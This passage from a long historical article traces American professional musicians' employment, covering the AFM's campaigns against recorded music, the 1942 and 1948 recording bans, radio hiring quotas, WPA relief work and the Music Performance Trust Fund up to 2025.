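The 2024 figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Musicians and Singers*. It is within 3 percent of the 1930 census count only by coincidence. The bureau counts jobs, so a person with two jobs can appear twice. It adds singers, and it puts school music teachers, music directors and composers in other categories. The total is about 5 jobs per 10,000 Americans, less than half the census rate of 1940, but leaving out so many teachers could account for much of the difference.

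The 2025 figure, reported in Wagedex's *Musicians and Singers Pay*, comes from the bureau's wage survey, which leaves out the self-employed. Self-employment made up 47 percent of the jobs in 2024, which leaves about 90,000 others. That is more than twice as many as the survey found, so the two counts must differ in other ways too.

Only 14 percent of the jobs in 2024, or about 24,000, were in the performing arts, spectator sports and related industries. Religious, civic and similar organisations provided 35 percent. Median pay was $42.45 an hour, against $23.80 for all occupations, but this covers only employees and cannot be converted to a yearly income. The bureau notes that many musicians find only part-time or occasional work. Some take a full-time job in another occupation and play on the side, as many did in the nineteenth century.

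The bureau expected the number of jobs to grow by 1 percent between 2024 and 2034. Its newer projection, listed in O*NET's *Browse by Industry*, is for little or no change between 2025 and 2035, with 17,400 openings a year, or about one for every ten jobs. In the earlier projection, most openings came from musicians who retired or moved to another occupation.

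## Advertising, work-sharing, hiring quotas and relief jobs, 1929 to 1941

Theatre owners could dismiss their orchestras only because other musicians had recorded the soundtracks. Many AFM locals, especially the one in St. Louis, wanted the union to order its members to stop recording. They hoped that sound films would then disappear and the theatre jobs would come back. James Petrillo, who led the Chicago local, was already arguing in 1929 that musicians, unlike other workers who lost their jobs to machines, were making the replacement themselves and so had a right to stop.

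Weber disagreed. He thought nobody could block a new technology permanently, and according to Leiter he warned that nothing would ruin a union "surer than to set its face against progress". He also feared that the film studios, which employed only a few hundred musicians, would offer them guaranteed annual salaries to leave the AFM. The union would then lose its best-paid members, and the studios would go on making sound films. The conventions of 1928 and 1929 supported him. Nobody can say whether the musicians would have left, because the AFM did not try a national recording ban until 1942, under Petrillo.

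Weber had little faith in pickets and boycotts either. He told his delegates in 1931 that people would not stay away from the cinema out of sympathy for men who had lost their jobs to a machine, and that a boycott would only advertise the films. He wanted to persuade audiences that they themselves were being cheated. He first tried to make this case on the radio, but the broadcasters, some of whom had business ties to the film companies, were unsympathetic, so the AFM bought space in newspapers.

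### The Music Defense League

The advertisements began late in 1929. The first ran in some 600 newspapers and, as Time described it, showed a robot plucking brutally at a harp while a muse wept and a dog howled. In later cartoons, collected in Smithsonian magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots*, the robot fed instruments into a meat grinder, nursed a baby and courted an unwilling muse. One advertisement carried the complaint that 300 musicians in Hollywood now supplied the music for thousands of theatres.

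Early in 1930 the union added a coupon to its advertisements. Anyone who signed and returned it joined the Music Defense League, free and without obligation. The AFM's magazine, International Musician (1930), argued that the many replies proved deep resentment, because advertisers knew how hard it was to get people to cut out a coupon even for a free sample. The union eventually received more than three million coupons.

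Leiter puts the campaign's cost at nearly $1 million over two years, and Smithsonian magazine puts it at over $500,000. The lower figure may come from the early months. Time reported at the launch that the union would spend as much as $500,000, and Poverty Bay Herald's *Canned Music* (February 1930) gave the figure as £100,000, then worth nearly $500,000. The money came from the 2 percent tax on theatre musicians' earnings. By Leiter's estimate, the same money would have paid about 190 theatre musicians $50 a week for two years.

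Leiter thinks the campaign slowed the loss of theatre jobs only slightly. Most of the theatre jobs left in 1929–30 had gone by 1934. His evidence that the public still cared about live music is a New York newspaper's street interviews, in which five people out of six wanted the orchestras back. Like the interviews, the coupons show that people liked live music, but signing one did not commit anybody to paying more for a ticket or avoiding a cinema that had no orchestra. An article reprinted in International Musician's *Musicians Look for the Silver Lining* (1932) called it a paradox that professional music was more popular than ever while professional musicians had never been in a worse economic position.

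Weber claimed much more for the advertising. He told the 1931 convention that it had turned the public against filmed musicals and protected the pay of players who still had theatre jobs. Both have simpler explanations. Weber himself had written that the country was "more than surfeited" with sound pictures, so audiences may have tired of musicals even without the advertising.

A strike threat probably did more for pay than the cartoons. In 1930 the five big theatre chains jointly demanded lower wages, longer hours and free rehearsals. Weber replied that he was ready to call a strike of every musician still working in a theatre, and five days later the chains dropped those demands. The union's defence fund of about $800,000 would have covered half pay for the strikers for little more than two weeks, by Leiter's wage figures, but the threat worked because theatres with stage shows still needed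 their orchestras. The chains refused to guarantee how many musicians they would employ or for how long, so the settlement protected rates of pay but did little for the number of jobs.

A member from Toledo, a city of 300,000 people, wrote to the union's magazine in 1931 that only nineteen musicians still worked in the city's theatres and that he could see no benefit from the campaign. Weber was still hopeful in 1932, and reported that some theatres were rehiring musicians because business was so bad that managers needed live acts to draw audiences. If theatres were rehiring, the recovery was too small or too short to show in the 1934 count.

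The AFM also encouraged its locals to hold a Living Music Day. A local newspaper printed a supplement of shop advertisements, each announcing a concert in the store that day, and the union local supplied the bands for free to advertise live music. More than 120 cities took part, as did Johannesburg in South Africa. Leiter found that a few occasional jobs followed, at fashion openings and other business events. The shops got most of the benefit. The union had meant the day to be annual, but very few locals wanted to repeat it.

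### Sharing the theatre jobs that remained

Unemployed members proposed that musicians with jobs give up some of their work. The conflict was sharpest in New York, where theatre jobs had fallen from about 3,100 to about 1,100, with a temporary recovery to 1,500 in the winter of 1930–31. Several thousand members came to one meeting of Local 802, the New York local. Members with jobs there opposed even a tax on their wages for a relief fund.

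Weber proposed to employers that musicians share jobs. The owner of the best-known theatre orchestra in the country said the orchestra was his main attraction and he would disband it rather than let the players rotate. Producers of musical comedies said their orchestras rehearsed with the show and could not change players every few weeks. Some vaudeville and picture houses were willing, but the union dropped the plan because it would have taken work from only some theatre musicians.

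The employers offered to hire 10 percent more musicians if the union cut theatre pay by a third. Weber refused, arguing that the lower wage would outlast the Depression. The arithmetic supports his refusal, since the employers would have had 10 percent more musicians for about 73 percent of the old wage bill.

New York's working members eventually accepted a small tax to help the unemployed. A series of one-dollar concerts at the Roxy Theatre gave work to about 100 extra players each Sunday and for a time added 30 to the theatre's regular orchestra. In Chicago, Petrillo's local paid jobless members from union funds to play in parks and charitable institutions, and handed out hundreds of baskets of goods a week.

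The federal government then asked for work-sharing nationwide. From 1933 the National Recovery Administration drew up codes of wages and hours for each industry, and under it theatres gave every musician with a steady job one week off in four and hired an unemployed player for that week. The employer's costs stayed the same. An orchestra of twelve could give steady work to three more people this way, but each of the twelve lost a quarter of his income. Managers complained that substitutes spoiled a well-rehearsed orchestra, and the regular players resented losing the pay. The AFM and the government abandoned the scheme in 1934, though locals could continue it. Even if every theatre had taken part, the scheme would have moved about 1,000 jobs' worth of work from employed to unemployed musicians without creating any new jobs.

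### The New York pickets, 1936 and 1937

In 1936 nearly 5,000 people attended the mass meeting that opened a campaign by Local 802, the New York musicians' union, to bring live performers back to the cinemas. According to Allegro, the local picketed theatres across the city, printed 50,000 buttons and gave shops 10,000 placards for their windows. Neighbourhood committees asked theatre managers in person for live music. The campaign brought no concrete results, and the picket lines thinned out over the winter.

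The local then concentrated on one chain, RKO, which ran 28 theatres in the city and had turned former vaudeville theatres into cinemas. Two hundred members held a sit-in strike at its Palace theatre. A week after the RKO campaign began, the local's delegates took fourteen proposals to the AFM's 1937 convention, including direct action against the studios and a ban on recording. The convention rejected them. Without national support and with its money running out, the local ended the strike on 8 July 1937.

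The musicians gained nothing permanent. They were trying to make owners restore jobs that had been gone for six or seven years, in cinemas that could stay open without them. In 1950 the country had 9,635 cinemas with 500 seats or more, but only 458 theatres employed any musicians, and only 57 of those did so all year. Leiter's totals imply that theatre musicians earned an average of roughly $1,730 that year. A musician who worked all of 1929 at the average theatre wage earned about $2,600, when prices were lower.

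### Federal relief work

In the early 1930s, some union locals asked the federal government to make the theatre chains keep more musicians. The government replied that it could not intervene for one trade. In 1935 it began to employ musicians itself through the Works Progress Administration (WPA), which gave public jobs to unemployed people on relief.

At first many of these musicians did manual labour. Nikolai Sokoloff, the conductor who ran the WPA's Federal Music Project, said that hundreds arrived "with swollen, calloused fingers" from outdoor jobs. In an early report, summarised in Time's *Music* pages, he counted 15,639 people whom the project had moved from non-musical relief work, including players, teachers, copyists and piano tuners. He had $7.6 million to spend on them, or about $490 each. The project employed more people than any of the government's other arts projects of the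 time (Taylor 2023, *The Federal Music Project*).

By Leiter's count, the WPA at its peak employed more than 12,000 AFM members and another 2,500 people who were music teachers or outside the union. That was about three times as many union musicians as theatres had employed in 1934. The AFM warmly supported the programme and opposed cuts to its budget and pay rates. It also pressed officials to let musicians play instead of doing unrelated work, though some administrators doubted that playing music was a proper form of relief.

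Access was unequal in at least some places. Although racial equality was one of the project's stated goals, every member of its band in Memphis, Tennessee, appears to be a white man in surviving photographs, according to Local 802 AFM's *For the People*.

The project was also meant to help musicians become self-supporting. The evidence that it did comes mostly from the WPA itself, in a 1938 appraisal that GG Archives' *The WPA Federal Music Project* reprints. The agency reported that:

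- the Boston Symphony had hired eight of its musicians and the Pittsburgh Symphony twelve;
- every subscription symphony orchestra in the country except one had hired at least some;
- several small groups had left together for private work;
- schools had taken on many of the project's teachers, of whom it had employed as many as 1,600.

These careers are real, but the agency chose which successes to publicise and gave no total. The two named orchestras account for 20 people out of nearly 16,000. The project's numbers fell to about 10,000 by 1938, but Congress was cutting relief budgets in those years, so the fall doesn't mean that 6,000 musicians had found jobs. The programme's clearest benefit is that it kept thousands of musicians playing when few private employers wanted them. It is not known whether that helped most of them after the programme closed in 1943.

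The project gave more than 4,500 performances a month to audiences that averaged over 600. The WPA hoped these concerts would lead people to pay for live music later. To reach places without an orchestra, it also supplied radio stations with recordings of its musicians. This added to the free recorded music that the AFM was trying to keep off the air.

### Records on the radio, in bars and in hotels

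Musicians played on the radio for free in the early 1920s because they valued the publicity. Union locals soon set wage scales for broadcasting, and stations found that a record was cheaper than a band. Some deliberately let listeners think the music was live. From 1927, federal rules required stations to announce recordings as recordings, and the AFM complained in 1930 that stations were ignoring the rules. Record companies printed "for home use only" on their labels, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1940 that the label could not stop a station from playing the disc.

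Stations could also do without local musicians by taking live programmes from a network, which sent one orchestra's performance to stations across the country. NBC and CBS, the largest networks, relied heavily on live music and moved in 1934 to eliminate recorded programmes from the stations they operated. Small independent stations relied on discs. According to a 1942 government survey cited in Wald's *Timeline of Labor Issues in the U.S. Music Industry*, a digest of earlier histories, programmes featuring music filled 76 percent of airtime, and more than 55 percent of those programmes used recordings. On stations without a network, the share using recordings was over 80 percent.

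Weber complained in 1937 that barely a tenth of the 600 commercial stations employed musicians, and that they provided fewer than 800 full-time jobs. Most of these stations had never employed an orchestra, so radio hurt musicians mainly by not creating jobs for the players theatres had let go, and by giving people free music at home.

Jukeboxes, the coin-operated record players in bars and cafés, replaced musicians more directly. By the early 1950s the country had more than half a million. Many stood in places too small to have hired a band. Leiter had no count of the jobs lost, but he guesses from the number of machines that they put hundreds of musicians out of work, including many in the two- and three-piece bands of small towns. The union could do nothing about jukeboxes, because a bar owner could install one without any musician's cooperation.

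Hotels and restaurants could also buy music by wire. In 1931 one company transmitted a three-piece non-union band from a New York hotel to more than fifty other hotels and restaurants. Muzak, founded in 1934, transmitted specially made recordings instead. In 1938 it promised the union's New York local that it would not supply any business that planned to replace live musicians. The union was afraid to enforce the promise fully because Muzak could have switched to ordinary records, and musicians would then have lost their recording work for Muzak as well.

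### The radio agreements of 1937 and 1938

The Chicago local had been pressing broadcasters for years. In December 1931 it demanded that stations employ a minimum number of musicians, and Broadcasting's *Demands of Chicago Musicians Fix Minimum Staff and Wages* reported this as a threat to the stations' income. The local also called a strike for New Year's Eve, partly to keep records out of sponsored programmes, but settled for shorter hours. In February 1937 Petrillo stopped Chicago members from recording without the local's permission. Weber now had a rival for the presidency and had to act.

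After turning down New York's proposals, the AFM's 1937 convention told Weber to begin a fight against mechanical music. He summoned the broadcasters and record companies and threatened a national radio strike and a halt to all recording. He demanded that every station that played records employ a number of union musicians acceptable to the AFM, and that no station send music to another that employed none. The stations answered that finding jobs at small stations was the union's problem.

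After 14 weeks they reached a compromise. The networks and their affiliates, the independently owned stations that carried network programmes, had been spending $3.5 million a year on musicians. They agreed to spend another $2 million on staff players for two years, with the networks' main stations paying a quarter of it. In 1938 stations without a network accepted a hiring quota too. Those with incomes above $20,000 had to spend 5.5 percent of their 1937 advertising sales above $15,000 on staff musicians. A station with sales of $55,000 had to spend $2,200 a year, enough for one musician at about $42 a week.

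According to Wald, by May 1938, 131 affiliates that had lacked a staff orchestra had one, and another 77 had enlarged theirs or raised wages. Nobody seems to have counted the new jobs, but the extra $2 million for musicians allows a rough estimate. It would have paid for about 450 jobs at the average salary implied by Weber's figures, about $4,400 a year, or about 950 at $40 a week, which is more plausible for a small station. The true number may be lower, because part of the money went to raises and the quotas also counted orchestra leaders' salaries.

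This threat succeeded because the networks still needed live musicians every day, and NBC could not fill its evenings without bands. The New York pickets had failed because cinemas could ignore a strike.

In November 1939 the Justice Department's antitrust division stated that forcing employers to hire "useless" or "unnecessary" workers was an unreasonable restraint of trade, and therefore illegal under the Sherman Act, the main US law against monopolies. The affiliates announced that they would not renew the quota agreements, which expired in 1940. The department's opinion was open to challenge, and in 1943, after the quotas had ended, the Supreme Court rejected the department's antitrust case against the AFM's recording ban.

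Petrillo, who became the union's president in June 1940, pressured stations one at a time. When a St. Paul station would not reach an agreement with the union local, he ordered ten famous bands off NBC and threatened to withdraw the network's own musicians, and the station gave in. He used the same method against a station in Richmond, Virginia. These victories did not replace a national quota. Leiter reports that the number of staff musicians fell after 1940 even though the number of radio stations grew. In 1946 Congress passed the Lea Act to restrict the union's pressure on broadcasters.

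### The responses ranked by jobs

Only federal relief created jobs on the scale of the roughly 18,000 that theatres had cut. The figures for radio and work-sharing are estimates.

| Response | Jobs produced | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Federal relief work, 1935–43 | About 15,000 at the peak, 10,000 by 1938 | Taxpayers |
| Radio agreements, 1938–40 | Perhaps 450 to 950 | Broadcasters |
| Roxy concerts in New York | 30 for a time, plus about 100 on Sundays | Ticket buyers, with a broadcaster's guarantee against losses |
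| Living Music Day | A few occasional engagements | Musicians, who played free |
| Rotating theatre jobs, to 1934 | None; shared existing work | Musicians who had jobs |
| Music Defense League, 1929–31 | None known; may have slowed losses slightly | Theatre musicians |
| New York pickets, 1936–37 | None that lasted | Local 802 |

The relief jobs went to musicians poor enough to qualify, whether soundtracks or the Depression had put them out of work. The radio agreements were much smaller, but they were the only response that made companies pay for new staff jobs because those companies used recordings or network music instead of local players.

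## The recording strikes and the royalty fund, 1942 to the present

The AFM won money from broadcasters in 1937 and 1938 because stations needed live musicians every day. Record companies needed musicians for every new disc, so the union could put the same pressure on them by refusing to record. Its president, James Petrillo, ordered members to stop recording on 1 August 1942. The ban lasted 27 months and ended when the last companies agreed to pay a small royalty on each disc into a fund that paid musicians to play free public concerts. The fund's successor still supports several thousand concerts a year.

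### Petrillo's argument and the Chicago trial

Petrillo had argued since 1929 that musicians who recorded were making their own replacement. Leiter reports that the union later compared musicians with coal miners. People burn coal once and then need more, so a miner's output does not put him out of work. But a record can be played thousands of times, and any of those plays may replace a paid performance.

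The argument applies better to musicians as a group than to the person who makes the record. A trumpeter in a recording studio earned a session fee and mostly displaced other people's work. If he refused the session, another trumpeter would take it and the tavern bands would lose their jobs anyway. Each player therefore had a good reason to record, even if recording harmed musicians overall. Only an organisation that could stop all of them at once could change the result.

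Petrillo first tried the idea with his Chicago ban of February 1937. Broadcasting (1950) described it as part of a drive to "end for all time the menacing threat" of canned music. The ban lasted 18 months and, by Leiter's figures, cost the members a quarter of a million dollars in wages. Companies could still record in New York or Los Angeles, so the Chicago players probably gave up this income without making records any scarcer.

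A national recording ban needed the support of nearly every good player in the country. When Petrillo became the AFM's president in 1940, the famous concert soloists and the Boston Symphony Orchestra were still outside the union. He brought both in before he called the ban. The Boston orchestra had resisted unions for 61 years, but by then it needed income from radio, tours and records to balance its budget, and it could not get that work without the union's cooperation.

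### The ban of 1942

Petrillo gave formal notice in late June 1942, but the companies had expected the ban. DownBeat (2022) describes marathon recording sessions from May to July at the three largest companies, RCA Victor, Columbia and Decca. On the last day before the ban, the bandleader Harry James recorded "I've Heard That Song Before", which became a hit the following spring. The companies also reissued old discs. Columbia had sold fewer than 8,000 copies of a 1939 recording by James's band with Frank Sinatra, who was then unknown. It reissued the disc in 1943 under Sinatra's name and sold a million.

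The ban covered only commercial records. Musicians kept playing on the radio, in clubs and at concerts, and Petrillo let them record for the armed forces.

The public strongly disliked the ban. In a Gallup poll at the end of the summer, 73 percent of respondents wanted the government to take legal action to stop Petrillo and 12 percent did not. The broadcasters' trade association campaigned against him, and he complained that it had spent $1.5 million publicising his middle name, Caesar. The government brought an antitrust case, but it failed because a federal judge accepted that the ban was part of a labour dispute.

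Petrillo's real target was radio. He told a Senate subcommittee in January 1943 that he was willing to negotiate, but he did not expect the record companies to provide much more employment and thought the radio stations could. Radio stations bought only 1 percent of records, while households bought about 80 percent and jukebox operators 19 percent. These shares understate radio's importance, because one disc played on the air could reach more listeners than thousands of discs in people's homes.

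In February 1943 the union proposed that the companies pay a fee on every record into a fund to reduce unemployment among musicians. Local 802 AFM's *The Silence Was Deafening* calls this approach novel because it asked employers to share responsibility for unemployment caused by new technology. The companies refused to pay into a fund that would benefit musicians they had never employed and that the union alone would control.

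The record companies also looked for ways around the ban. In July 1943 Bing Crosby recorded a hit for Decca with a choir in place of a band, after Decca's president asked Petrillo whether that would break the strike. Sinatra, Perry Como and Dick Haymes soon did the same. Petrillo then warned the leading singers that the union would take account of what they had done, and they stopped. The companies also tried harmonicas and ocarinas, which the union's rules did not cover, but few people bought these records. Some records came in from Mexico and Cuba, but the British musicians' union blocked exports from Britain.

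The war made it easier for the companies to wait out the ban. Shellac made up about a fifth of the material in each disc, India was the only source, and the government limited how much the companies could use. Leiter argues that this made the ban less of a burden, since the companies could not have pressed many more records anyway. The Music Performance Trust Fund (2022), which runs the free concerts today, instead says in its own history that the shortage helped the union by making records scarce. The timing fits Leiter's account better, because the last two large companies gave in only after the government had raised the shellac quotas.

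### Why the companies gave in

Decca, which had no other business to support it, signed an agreement in September 1943. Columbia and RCA Victor held out for another 14 months, while almost every other record company accepted terms like Decca's. Columbia belonged to the CBS radio network and RCA Victor to the company that owned NBC, so network profits helped them withstand the loss of new recordings. Their owners also feared that if they paid a royalty on records, the union would demand one from the networks.

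The government could not end the strike either. In March 1944 a panel of the National War Labor Board, which settled wartime labour disputes, recommended ordering the musicians back to work without any royalty. In June the full board ordered them back too, but told the two sides to negotiate payments to a fund. The union refused to end the strike until the companies signed.

On 4 October President Roosevelt asked Petrillo to obey the board, telling the union that "what you regard as your loss will be your country's gain" (University of Maryland Libraries, *The Recording Ban of 1942*). Petrillo had promised the union's 1942 convention that he would lift the ban if Roosevelt asked. He now refused, because most companies had since signed and he would not give better terms to the two that had not. Roosevelt did not seize the companies, on the grounds that the strike was not unduly hindering the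 war effort.

Competition from Decca pushed Columbia and RCA Victor to settle. Decca could record nearly all the new songs, and its rivals' artists were starting to leave. The violinist Jascha Heifetz, who had long recorded exclusively for RCA Victor, left for Decca, and the trade press reported that the bandleader Tommy Dorsey was talking to Decca too. Columbia and RCA Victor agreed to terms on Saturday, 11 November 1944. According to Motion Picture Herald (1944), RCA Victor made its first recording at 1.43 the next afternoon. A clause added to both companies' contracts let their artists record for companies outside the dispute if the union struck against either company again.

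The ban could last this long because musicians had too much to lose by breaking it. The union could expel anyone who recorded, and an expelled musician could not play in unionised establishments, where most professionals earned the larger part of their living. In 1929 Weber had feared that film studios would lure players out of the union with guaranteed salaries. Record companies were in a weaker position than the studios, because session fees only supplemented the income of most musicians they wanted.

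### The ban and the decline of the big bands

The large dance bands that had dominated popular music in the 1930s lost ground to singers and small groups after the war. *World War II and the ASCAP and Musicians Strikes*, a chapter in a university textbook, states that the strike "certainly accelerated" this change, but that other factors also contributed, particularly the war. The University of Maryland Libraries also list the decline of the big bands among the strike's effects, but neither source gives any data.

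There is a plausible reason to believe them. For more than a year, a new song could reach record buyers only through singers, if at all, and reissues such as Sinatra's made stars of singers the public had known as bandleaders' employees. But Petrillo soon warned the singers to stop recording. Bands could still play on radio and in dance halls throughout the ban, and those under contract to Decca could record again after 13 months.

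The war also made it harder for large groups of musicians to travel around the country. Transport difficulties forced the cancellation of many concerts in a symphony series that the AFM organised in 1943, and touring dance bands presumably had similar trouble.

One could separate the two causes by comparing Decca's bands, which could record from September 1943, with those at Columbia and RCA Victor, which had to wait until November 1944. Both groups faced the same war, so if the ban did much of the damage, the second group should have declined faster. None of these accounts makes that comparison, so the claim remains unproved. DownBeat describes a better-documented loss. The bands of Earl Hines and Billy Eckstine made few commercial records while their players were developing bebop.

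### What the royalty bought

Companies paid a royalty on each record that rose with its price, from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record to five cents on a two-dollar record, and 2.5 percent of the price of anything more expensive. Motion Picture Herald gave the fee on a two-dollar record as two cents. Leiter's figure of five cents is more likely to be right, because it is 2.5 percent of two dollars, the same rate as for more expensive records. Companies that rented out transcriptions, discs made only for broadcasting, paid 3 percent of the rental income. About 600 companies eventually signed.

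The people who used records in place of musicians paid none of this. Leiter says the price of records did not rise, so the settlement cost radio stations nothing. The union also gave up its demand that stations stop playing records and gained no direct control over jukeboxes.

Royalties came to more than $4.5 million for the years through 1947. The union began spending the money in February 1947 and had used almost all of it by 1950, on nearly 19,000 free performances at places such as veterans' hospitals and public schools. Dances for teenagers were the most common type and symphony concerts the least common.

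The machine-read text of Leiter's book gives the number of single engagements these performances provided as "450,00", so a digit is missing or misplaced. The number is almost certainly 450,000, which would mean that the average engagement paid about $10 and the average performance employed about 24 musicians. If it were 45,000, the average engagement would have paid about $100 and each performance would have employed only two or three people. That is hard to believe, because the programme included many bands and orchestras, and a three-hour recording session, some of the best-paid work in music, paid $41.25.

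On that reading, the fund provided about two engagements for each of the AFM's 216,000 members over three years. It spent roughly $1.5 million a year, enough to employ about 580 musicians full time at the average theatre wage of 1929, compared with the about 18,000 jobs that theatres had cut.

The union also made little attempt to direct the money to the people who had lost those jobs. In the first round, locals received $10.43 for every member in good standing, except that the three largest received only $2 for each member beyond their first 5,000. A local with 20,000 members would have received an average of about $4.11 per member, while a small-town local received two and a half times as much. Perhaps two members in five had stopped playing by then, but they still counted towards their local's share. Locals chose whom to hire, and some members complained that the jobs went to favourites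 rather than the unemployed.

A similar complaint had come up in 1943, when the AFM spent more than $100,000 on wages for nearly 80 free concerts by leading symphony orchestras. Roosevelt had suggested free concerts for smaller communities. Some members objected that the union was paying musicians who already earned high wages while others had no work. The AFM admitted that symphony recordings did not displace live musicians.

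### Standbys, school orchestras and the Lea Act

The AFM also got money from radio through standbys. When a station broadcast amateurs, non-union players or travelling musicians from another city, the union required it to pay union musicians to be present while the others performed, or to pay a fee instead. In 1942 a union band stood by while a navy band broadcast from a graduation ceremony at a naval training station. Major Edward Bowes, who ran a popular amateur show, paid the union an average of $150 a week.

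Paying standbys gave musicians money but gave audiences no more live music, which made the practice easy to ridicule. But a dispute over children did the union more political damage. NBC had broadcast summer concerts from the National Music Camp at Interlochen, Michigan, since 1930. In July 1942 Petrillo made the network cancel the series because the 160 young players did not belong to the union. NBC filled the time with its own studio orchestra and hired no extra musicians. Leiter, who is generally sympathetic to Petrillo, thinks forcing the cancellation was a mistake that could have brought musicians very little work even if it had gone well.

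Petrillo revived the quarrel early in 1944 by boasting to his members that no school orchestra had played on the networks the previous year. The camp's founder sent the statement to the Senate. Congress was also angry about Petrillo's pressure on radio stations to hire more staff musicians, including an 11-month wartime strike in St. Paul, and in April 1946 it passed the Lea Act. The law made it a crime to force a broadcaster to:

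- employ more people than it needed, or pay money instead of employing them;
- pay for services that nobody performed, or pay more than once for the same service;
- pay for the right to make or use recordings;
- refuse non-commercial educational programmes or broadcasts from abroad.

The maximum penalty was a year in prison and a $1,000 fine. Petrillo challenged the law by calling a strike at a Chicago station that employed three musicians and had refused to hire three more. The government said the station's switchboard operator and another woman in the office then did the strikers' work. In June 1947 the Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to three. A lower court later acquitted Petrillo because the government had not proved that he had tried to force the station to hire people it did not need.

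The union stopped collecting standby fees from radio stations, and in 1948 it agreed to stop using the networks to make their affiliates hire more musicians. Radio still provided 2,450 steady staff jobs in 1949, which paid an average of about $4,400 a year, but only 501 of the country's more than 2,100 licensed AM stations employed musicians year-round. Leiter says the number of staff jobs fell substantially in the years after the law. He does not separate the law's effect from that of television, which was spreading at the same time.

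### The Taft-Hartley Act and the strike of 1948

The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, a general labor law, threatened the royalty fund. It required employers and unions to have equal control of any welfare fund that employers paid for, and it limited the fund's benefits to those employers' workers and their families. The AFM controlled its fund alone and spent the money on musicians, most of whom had never worked for a record company.

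The recording contracts expired at the end of 1947, and on 1 January 1948 the AFM's members stopped recording again. Petrillo had told Congress that it could not "make a law to make us go to work", and he said the members would never record again.

The second strike was weaker than the first. The large companies had stockpiled so many recordings that, in Leiter's view, they would have lost money if the strike had ended at once. They lacked only new hit songs. Imports grew, and more musicians recorded under false names. Petrillo also had reason to fear that Congress would pass another law against him, and in September he agreed to negotiate.

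The settlement of 14 December 1948 kept the royalty but ended the union's control of the money. An independent trustee would spend it on free concerts and could hire musicians whether or not they belonged to the AFM. The companies appointed the first trustee, Samuel Rosenbaum, and the Secretary of Labor was to choose his successors. Variety (1948) reported that companies signed a separate agreement to pay the royalties to the trustee. The government's lawyers accepted the arrangement because the trustee did not represent the union. The fund's official purpose was also to benefit the public, so the rule about employers' own workers apparently did not apply.

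Companies now paid from 1 percent of the price of records under a dollar to 2.5 percent for those over two dollars. The new trust received $270,000 in its first year, according to AFM Local 655's *A Brief History of the Music Performance Fund*. Rosenbaum thought the old system had worked well and copied much of it. He ran the trust until 1970.

### The recording musicians' revolt

The musicians who made the records had been on strike for more than 38 months in the 1940s, but none of the royalty went to them. In Allegro's *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016), the session player Jay Berliner calls Petrillo their enemy. Berliner says most of the recipients were at best part-time musicians with other occupations. Members of the big-city locals widely believed Petrillo used the fund to win votes from small locals at the union's conventions. The first fund's allocation formula did favour small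 locals, although spreading concerts across the country would have required something similar.

Berliner cites a 1956 Reader's Digest article reporting that the fund had divided $2.08 million among 179,000 musicians the year before, an average of $11.60 each. The article attacked Petrillo, but its average is close to the roughly $10 that an engagement paid under the first fund. Payments that small could not replace a lost livelihood.

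Television made the quarrel worse. Petrillo had banned musicians from television in 1945 because he feared that filmed programmes would do to them what sound film had done to theatre orchestras. He lifted the ban in 1948. In 1951 he negotiated a deal that required producers to pay 5 percent of a show's budget into the trust fund before hiring any musicians, and another 5 percent if the show ran again. The payment was meant to compensate musicians for recordings, but it made live musicians more expensive to hire. Record companies had found the royalty hard to avoid because they could not make popular records without union players, but television producers could avoid the 5 percent by using recorded music from abroad. By 1955, Berliner says, 80 percent of the shows did so.

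In 1955 the union also diverted to the fund a $25 payment that film musicians had received whenever a studio sold one of their films to television. A group of Los Angeles musicians, led by the trumpeter Cecil Read, then sued the AFM for $15 million and founded a rival union, the Musicians Guild of America. In July 1958 the Guild won the right to bargain for the television musicians. It gave up the 5 percent payment in return for a guarantee of at least one recording session for every 13 episodes of a show.

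Petrillo left the presidency that year, and in 1961 his successor, Herman Kenin, persuaded the Guild's members to return. Half the money that had been going to the trust fund would now go to the musicians who had played on the records. The AFM reinstated the members it had expelled, cancelled their fines and gave recording musicians the right to vote on their own contracts. It later settled the lawsuits for $3.5 million.

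Berliner tells this story from the recording musicians' side, but his complaint about the fund is strong. Petrillo's argument justified taking money from players who gained by recording and giving it to players who lost work because of it. But by the mid-1950s, most of the recipients could not have been such players. There were far too many of them, and the union had never asked them to show a loss. The 1961 agreement redirected half of the money to the musicians who made the recordings, as ordinary pay rather than compensation.

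### The fund after the compact disc

The trust fund grew with record sales and peaked in the early 1980s. The New York Sun's *Concert Fund Dries Up* puts its income then at more than $20 million a year, enough for 55,000 performances. NPR's *A Dwindling Trust Puts Free Concerts On The Rocks* (2011) gives almost 70,000 performances and a budget of $32 million, apparently also for a single year. *Swan Song for Nonprofit with Expiring Business Model* (McCambridge, 2011) reports a fall of more than 93 percent between 1982 and 2010, which implies at least 63,000 performances in 1982.

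File sharing and falling CD sales then cut the royalties. In 2005 the union and the companies negotiated a contract without the fund's involvement that gave it no share of download income. By 2011 the trustee's staff had fallen from 32 people to three, and he expected the fund to close.

The Music Performance Trust Fund survived because the royalty now covers streaming and some licensing income as well as physical discs. Its *2023-24 Annual Report* (2025) and *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025) show a partial recovery.

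| Year | Money | Free performances | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1980s | Over $20 million received a year | 55,000 a year | The New York Sun |
| 2004 | $10 million in wages | 11,000 | AFM Local 655 |
| 2007 | $3.4 million received | 9,060 | The New York Sun |
| 2010 | Just over $2 million spent | Just over 2,700 | NPR |
| 2022–23 | $5.2 million received | 4,040 | Music Performance Trust Fund |
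| 2023–24 | $5.6 million received | 4,824 | Music Performance Trust Fund |
| 2024–25 | $4.6 million in grants | 4,728 | Music Performance Trust Fund |

McCambridge's count of 4,408 concerts for 2010 differs from NPR's, possibly because the two used different accounting years. The wages for 2004 probably include money from local sponsors, who share the cost of the concerts. The amounts are not adjusted for inflation, so the fall since the 1980s is larger in real terms.

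In the year to April 2025, about a quarter of the performances took place in centres for older people, and a third were jazz. The average grant was a little under $1,000 per performance. Three companies supplied about 97 percent of the royalties. The year's grants would come to about $27 a job if spread evenly over the 169,800 jobs that the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted for American musicians and singers in 2024, though some of the money goes to Canada.

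## Performers' legal right to be paid when records are played

Record companies paid into the royalty fund because the AFM could stop its members from recording. Some performers wanted a payment that did not depend on a strike, so they asked the courts, and then legislatures, for a right to be paid whenever somebody broadcast their records or played them in public.

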